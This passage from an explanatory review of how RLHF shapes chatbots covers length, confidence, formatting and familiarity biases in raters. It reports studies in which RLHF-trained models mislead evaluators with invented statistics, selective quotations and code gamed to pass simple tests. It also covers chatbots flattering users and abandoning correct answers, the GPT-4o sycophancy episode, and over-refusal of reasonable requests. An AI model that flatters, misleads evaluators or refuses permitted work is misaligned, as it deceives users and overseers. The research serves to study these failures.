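| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT after ordinary RLHF | Win rate over SFT after training on length alone |
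|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which kept the answers much shorter, the figure was 15.1%.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

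$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens, a target set between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. OpenAI models, used in place of human raters, rated the resulting answers about as highly as those from ordinary RLHF.

These AI raters may have favoured length, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped, because padding an answer with repetition would move the chatbot far from its starting model, so the easiest way to write more was to add description. Without the penalty, the win rates for length-only training fell to 53% and 51%.

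A longer answer can be better because it is more complete. Hosking and colleagues' workers preferred longer answers, but only until repetition became a problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, according to a later summary by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *From Lists to Emojis*.

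Raters in the original WebGPT data had a fairly weak preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices, not much better than always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most pairs of answers and relied heavily on a few easy pairs, in which raters usually preferred the longer answer.

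The researchers tried several ways to correct for length. During reinforcement learning, they strengthened the KL penalty, subtracted points for length or left out very long answers. The chatbot's answers were usually shorter than after ordinary RLHF but still longer than the SFT model's, and some runs failed to raise the reward at all. The researchers also balanced the comparisons so that shorter answers won as often as longer ones, with mixed results. On Stack, the average answer length fell to 148 tokens, and the AI raters preferred the answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with answer length.

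The models and AI raters in this study are now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The experiment is still a useful check on any claimed improvement, because a training method should at least produce better results than simply rewarding length.

### Confident wording

To test whether a confident tone hides mistakes, Hosking and colleagues gave five chatbots hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to respond assertively and persuasively, as if the chatbot knew the subject well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error.

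| Instruction about tone | Marked by workers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Although they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, the workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers marked errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for cautious ones.

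Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. But neither point easily explains why workers missed so much more in the assertive answers.

Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused the other, since an answer may sound more assertive because it is good. The evidence that RLHF makes chatbots sound more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

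Demonstrations can carry the same bias, especially if a chatbot wrote them. For example, the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its authoritative tone but not its knowledge.

Confidence is a merit when the answer is right, and rewarding caution has its own drawbacks. The cautious instruction made the chatbots refuse 24% of reasonable requests, up from 3.5%. InstructGPT may also have given its evasive answer about the cannonball because raters rewarded hedging.

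Hosking and colleagues recommend using either trained raters with an incentive to be accurate or several raters per answer whose judgements are carefully combined, but they didn't test either approach. They found that workers who first checked answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. A checklist can therefore make raters give more weight to the mistakes they find, but it doesn't help with mistakes they miss because an answer sounds confident.

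### Lists, bold text and emojis

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two language models and choose the better answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined about 50,000 of these choices and found that visitors tended to prefer answers with lists, bold text and exclamation marks, but showed no such preference for emojis. Better models may use more formatting, so this doesn't prove that visitors chose the answers because of their formatting.

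For a more direct test, the researchers removed one feature at a time from formatted answers, which gave them pairs that differed only in that feature. They then tested several reward models on these pairs. One, trained on 700,000 comparisons, preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time, the version with a list 68.5% of the time, and the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

A reward model can learn a preference for lists or bold text from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 pairs after removing examples containing either, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the dataset) in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without it, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. However, the filtering had left almost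 nothing in the data to contradict the added pairs. Formatted answers sometimes lose in ordinary data, so 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

Training the chatbot then amplified the preference for formatting, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer's content. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of answers increased the use of formatting. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and iterative DPO increased it more, because the chatbot kept generating new answers for the biased reward model to score.

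The model trained only on demonstrations used much less formatting than Meta's finished Llama 3 chatbot of the same size. But how much formatting such a model uses depends on who wrote the demonstrations. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model to imitate ChatGPT's answers, which made it use lists almost as often as ChatGPT did.

The simplest correction is to delete every pair that contains the formatting. In Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' data, this removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. They had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, *q* for quality and *f* for format. The sum of the two scores has to predict raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry model, and training adds another loss:

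$$L_{\text{format}} = |\rho(q,n)| - \rho(f,n)$$

Here *n* is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when *q* is unrelated to the amount of formatting and *f* rises with it. The developer can then train the chatbot on *q* alone. Correcting for both features reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. The reward model's accuracy on standard tests fell by at most about one percentage point, and its accuracy on reasoning improved.

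The method can also remove credit for a real merit. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but a quality score can't fully reflect this if it must be unrelated to the number of list items.

Chatbot Arena's operators took a different approach and corrected the ranking of models. A control of this kind adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a_A - a_B + w\,(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

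Here *a* is each model's estimated ability, *z* is a feature of its answer, such as length, and *w* is how much that feature affects votes. If there are several features, each has its own term. Suppose two models are equally able, but visitors choose the one with longer answers 60% of the time. If a length difference of this size usually has the same effect in votes on other models, the calculation attributes the advantage to length and gives both models the same estimated ability.

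LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the Chatbot Arena ranking changed after LMSYS controlled for length and formatting. The post was partly a response to the high rank of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* discusses some of that model's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It notes GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests. Controlling for style can't account for the votes Claude lost by refusing.

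A follow-up, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controlled for emojis and positive or negative tone. It analyzed votes that people had already cast, and it acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better. Controlling for length has the same problem, because if longer answers are more complete, the correction removes credit that a model deserves.

### Familiar wording

People also tend to prefer text that resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in cognitive psychology. The probability a base model assigns to a text is one measure of how familiar the text is likely to seem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the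 answers are equally correct.

We can write the bias as an extra term in the reward, using the starting model's probability as the measure of familiarity:

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *u* is the quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}$$

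If α is zero, answers of equal quality keep their original proportions. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the starting model writes one of three equally good stories. It names the keeper Elias with probability 0.5, Tom with 0.3 and Ravi with 0.2. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the trained chatbot chooses Elias 66% of the time. If α rises to 0.5, the exponent is 6, and the chatbot chooses Elias 95% of the time and Ravi 0.4%, even though raters would prefer the Elias story to the Ravi story in only 61% of comparisons.

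Better reward models and more data don't remove this bias, because it is in the raters' actual preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfect estimate of those preferences can preserve it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider typicality bias a central cause of the loss of variety after post-training. But training on a reward can narrow a chatbot's answers even without typicality bias, since a small preference for any style is enough.

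SFT does not inherently narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, its effect depended on the model and dataset, and some fine-tuned models gave more varied answers than the target. But repetitive training texts can teach a model to repeat itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

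Familiar wording often helps because it is easy to read. A narrower range of answers also does little harm when a question has one right answer and the model's most common answer is correct. It is a bigger problem when someone wants ten ideas for a story.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a correction that needs no further training. The user asks the chatbot for several possible answers and the probability of each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with asking for all the answers at once, without probabilities. On a set of simple questions with many possible answers, where the models gave up to 100 answers, asking for all of them covered 92.4% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Asking for many answers clearly helped, since one answer covered only 6.1%, but asking for probabilities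 seems to have added little.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A chatbot that learns to argue better for its answers will be more useful when it is right, but its errors will also be more misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect without any instruction or incentive to deceive.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it in full. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the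 program and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

Both models started with SFT on demonstrations. For the question task, the researchers then used PPO with one of two reward models, trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

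| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators approved of more answers after RLHF, but the models were hardly more accurate. The last column includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first row, the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF than they would have by tossing a coin.

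Evaluators made at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer might contradict itself or invent irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

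Evaluators accepted more than 40% of the model's wrong answers even when it had been trained only on demonstrations (SFT). RLHF then rewarded the model for winning approval, which SFT had not done, and made its mistakes considerably harder to catch.

The results come from 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of task, and the programming experiment used a crude test in place of human judgement. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' time or skill, so the effect might be smaller for experts given an hour. But giving more time to the raters who supply training data may not prevent the problem. The people whose judgements of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the chatbot still became more misleading.

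When the researchers instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. Developers can do this only where they have a reliable check, such as a thorough set of tests for a program. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing. Language models could also help evaluators by writing critiques or extra tests, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried this on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

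## Do raters teach chatbots to agree with the user?

Suppose the user who asks about boiling an egg adds, "I think it's twelve minutes." A chatbot can correct her or confirm that twelve minutes gives a perfect soft yolk. Confirming it would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when correction or qualification is needed. Agreeing with a user who says six minutes isn't sycophancy, because she is right.

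Human rankings contain a bias towards answers that confirm the user's view, but it is small and varies between datasets. The usual explanation for why chatbots agree with users is that the reward model learns this bias and reinforcement learning strengthens it. However, some sycophantic behaviour appears before a model receives any ranked feedback.

### How chatbots give way

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The chatbots praised a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more when the user said they had written it or liked it, and less when the user said they disliked it. They also repeated users' mistakes. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often analysed it as that poet's work, although they could identify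 the right poet if asked.

Even when users said they were really not sure, suggesting a wrong answer lowered the chatbots' accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The researchers also challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In response, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India.

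A chatbot should sometimes reconsider when a user objects, since the user may know better. But these users gave no evidence, and the chatbots backed down even on answers they had said they were highly confident in.

### What the rankings reward

To find out whether raters had encouraged chatbots to agree with the user, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of ranked answers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a weighted sum of these features replaces the difference in reward. Each weight estimates how much a feature matters when the others are equal. The model predicted 71.3% of the choices not used in the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

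Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

In another experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they selected the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic replies and compared it with corrections. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This may partly be because the model gives higher scores to more detailed replies. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply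 still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, so they had to judge which argument was more convincing. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, which shows that a rater can favour a sycophantic answer without being flattered by it.

Training against such a reward model made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but not all. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as reinforcement learning went on. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their wrong suggestions less often. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or demonstrations had probably contributed,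 and training against the reward model didn't remove the behaviour.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective, which multiplies the probability of each answer *y* by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward and β is the weight of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.)

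Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over its agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average over its corrections. The probability of agreement after training, *p*′, then satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

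Agreement becomes more common if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, and less common if it is smaller.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a bias within the range that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found for single features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.20/β), which is 1.22 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.1.

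| Agreement before training | With β = 1 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |

When β is 1, a model that agreed with the user half the time before training ends up agreeing as often as raters prefer the answer that agrees. As in the "delve" example, a weaker penalty amplifies this preference, and the starting model limits the amplification.

In practice, answers within each group have different rewards. When optimisation is weak (large β), only the groups' average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average. With stronger optimisation, a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy, with a reward of −0.1, and the tenth is eloquent, with a reward of 0.5. The agreeing answers average −0.04, slightly worse than the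 corrections. With β at 1, agreement falls from 50% to 49.5%. With β at 0.1, it rises from 50% to 94%, because the chatbot learns to give the eloquent answer.

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, gives no direct information about the gap. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices correctly, this average has the same sign as the average reward gap. If the model is only approximate, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

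The average log odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. Nine win 60% of the time, but the tenth recommends something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet the average log odds is −0.09, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly less common.

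### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

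The researchers then used best-of-*n* sampling. As *n* grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the average reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A mixture of both kinds of question could explain why optimisation had mixed effects on Claude's sycophancy.

These reward models scored the correction above the agreeing answer on most questions, so the results don't support the idea that optimisation always encourages agreement. Both kinds of answer also came from explicit instructions, and a chatbot's ordinary answers might score differently.

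The reason raters would favour agreement is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may seem more supportive, or that the rater may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

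The same theory leads to a correction. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the 55% example, the penalty λ is 0.20 for both values of β. This cancels the reward gap, so the model keeps agreeing half the time. In the example where one answer in ten is eloquent, no penalty is needed when β is 1, but λ is 0.27 when β is 0.1.

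Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of reinforcement learning, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. By that measure, it preserves as much of the rest of the training as possible. But it only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the starting model already agrees with half of users' mistakes, the corrected model will too.

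The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. The developer must also reliably detect answers that endorse false beliefs, or the chatbot could learn to endorse a mistake through selective framing that goes undetected. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of resources, so the researchers also derive a single average penalty for all false-belief prompts. They didn't train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting the best of several answers.

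### Meta's audit of three datasets

The theory shows what a bias in the rankings could do, but not how large the bias is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in HH-RLHF, in votes from Chatbot Arena, and in Community Alignment, the multi-country dataset whose creators deliberately varied the candidate answers. Unlike most earlier work, the audit separates warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim.

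A language model sorted each user's claims into categories such as valid, invalid, contested and impossible to verify. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In one of the researchers' examples, a landlord's neglect has made a user's daughter ill, and the user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with reviews from several fake accounts. A good answer accepts the grievance but challenges the fake reviews. An answer that supports the whole plan counts as inappropriate agreement.

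The researchers graded 41,783 examples. The margins in the table are percentage-point differences. The first margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
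| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Margin, inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Margin, inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Part of the preference for agreement is reasonable. In all three datasets, raters favoured answers that agreed with valid factual claims and tended to reject answers that challenged them. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than the others to agree inappropriately.

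But Chatbot Arena's margin of 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is hard to explain this way. Visitors there judge answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture about raters who write the prompts. It isn't a clean test, because the datasets also differ in their questions, users and instructions. The pattern also varies by subject. Among American participants in Community Alignment, the margin for invalid factual claims was 10.1 points, although that dataset showed almost no preference for agreement overall.

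The margin in favor of the more agreeable answer also varied with the user's attitude. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when the user invited criticism. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, so visitors slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

The grading is reliable enough for broad comparisons but not for fine ones. In a check on 299 answers, the AI grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. But when the researchers repeated the audit with two other language models, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable in only 54 to 61% of answer pairs. All three graders still found a positive overall margin in every dataset. Three of the researchers had helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest margin.

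The definition of sycophancy is open to dispute. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that sycophancy concerns how people relate to each other, yet research on chatbots doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. A user might find an answer reasonably tactful even though a grader considers it inappropriate agreement.

### How a small bias could still matter

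The theorem depends on pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately. The margins for inappropriate agreement, which look too small to explain much, also include pairs in which both answers did or neither did. We can use the audit's figures to exclude those pairs, then apply the same calculation as in the 55% example.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
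| Share of all pairs that are mixed | 15.2% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Mixed pairs in which raters chose the inappropriate agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Implied reward gap | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Agreement after training, from 50%, with β = 0.1 | 96% | 89% | 54% |

A 2-point margin in Chatbot Arena therefore corresponds to a 55% preference in mixed pairs, which strong optimisation could turn into agreement 89% of the time. The audit is compatible with the amplification theory, which describes how optimisation can strengthen the preference that the audit measures in the data.

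The last row is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the same reward gap for every prompt, but the audit found that the gap varies widely. It also attributes the whole preference to agreement, though the agreeing answers may have won because they were longer or clearer. Controlling for such differences could make the gap smaller or larger.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a dataset full of valid user claims, where agreement is appropriate, could still teach a reward model to favor agreement in general. The model would then reward agreeing with the user who says twelve minutes as well as the user who says six, though only six is right. Reward models do learn broad shortcuts like this for layout and length, but the audit didn't test whether they do for agreement.

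The researchers audited the rankings but didn't train any model on them. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical chatbots, one on the original rankings and one on a version that no longer favours inappropriate agreement, then compare how often each agrees with users when it shouldn't. The researchers recommend checking and reweighting preference data before training, but they haven't shown how much this would help. The link between raters' choices and a finished chatbot's sycophancy is plausible, but its size is unknown.

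### Agreement before ranked feedback

If raters were the only cause, sycophancy should first appear when training on rankings begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots. It used multiple-choice questions to measure two behaviours separately: deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and abandoning an answer after the user objected.

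Every base model already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of the effect came from the mention of an option alone, since stating that B was one of the listed options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

Post-training made the models more confident in their answers, which can hide their deference to the user. Suppose a base model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 and the user's wrong option 0.1. The log-odds in favor of the right option are ln 9, or about 2.2, so a user's claim that shifts them by 3 toward the wrong option changes the model's choice. If post-training raises the right option's probability to 0.99 and lowers the wrong option's to 0.01, the log-odds rise to about 4.6. The same claim still shifts them by 3, but the model's choice stays the same. A chatbot that rarely changes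 its answer may therefore just be more confident, including when it is wrong.

Post-training produced most of the models' tendency to give way when a user disagreed. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and 6 to 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user also named a different option, post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases.

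This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any training on rankings. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest after SFT, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew during both SFT and DPO. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to give way, and training on rankings can strengthen or weaken that tendency. Human raters may still have influenced the models indirectly, if some of the demonstrations came from chatbots trained on their rankings.

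Other studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. According to Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to give way under similar challenges grows mainly during preference training, while Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that small base models already give way about half the time. Some of the disagreement is probably because the studies call different behaviours sycophancy. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and without reasoning first, so larger chatbots may behave differently.

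### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

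OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

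Changing the relative weights of two rewards can reverse what a chatbot learns. Suppose the main reward favours correcting the user by 0.3, and users' feedback favours agreeing by 0.5. If feedback supplies 20% of the combined reward, correcting scores higher by 0.14. If it supplies 50%, agreeing scores higher by 0.10. With β at 0.1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would agree 20% of the time with feedback at 20%, and 73% of the time with feedback at 50%. OpenAI's accounts don't include the actual weights.

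Unlike a contractor ranking answers, a user who gives a thumbs-up is also judging an answer to her own message, usually without an alternative to compare it with or instructions on what to reward. If she believes eggs need twelve minutes, she has little reason to mark down an answer that confirms it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

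OpenAI's tests before the release didn't measure sycophancy directly. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and in a small trial, users seemed to like it. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, which couldn't reveal the problem if users' approval was part of the cause. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' responses were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

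OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat personality and behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let users opt in to an early testing phase and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in its training feedback.

OpenAI also planned to offer more personalisation, which may work against its other plans. It had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues later put a short profile of an invented user before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. For GPT-4o, it rose from about 28% to 46%. The increase ranged from 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini to 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, which almost never agreed inappropriately with or without a profile. The profiles were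 artificial and closely matched to the questions, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

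## How does emotion enter the training data?

Emotion can enter the training data in four ways. Demonstrations may have a warm tone, meaning one that is friendly, caring and emotionally validating. Raters may prefer warm answers. Users may express feelings in their prompts, which can affect the answers that people write or choose. A rater's own state, such as stress after hours of reading distressing text, may also affect her choices.

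The evidence is strongest for demonstrations, because a controlled experiment found that warm ones can make chatbots less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Raters tend to favour warm answers, but warmth may not be the reason. Researchers have mostly tested how finished chatbots respond to emotional prompts, not how those prompts affect the training data. A rater's own emotional state may also matter, but there is no data on this yet.

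### Training five chatbots to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford tested whether changing a chatbot's tone also changes its accuracy. They started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection that ChatGPT users had posted online. They drew equally on factual questions, creative tasks, technical tasks, requests for advice, refusals and everything else, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of conversation.

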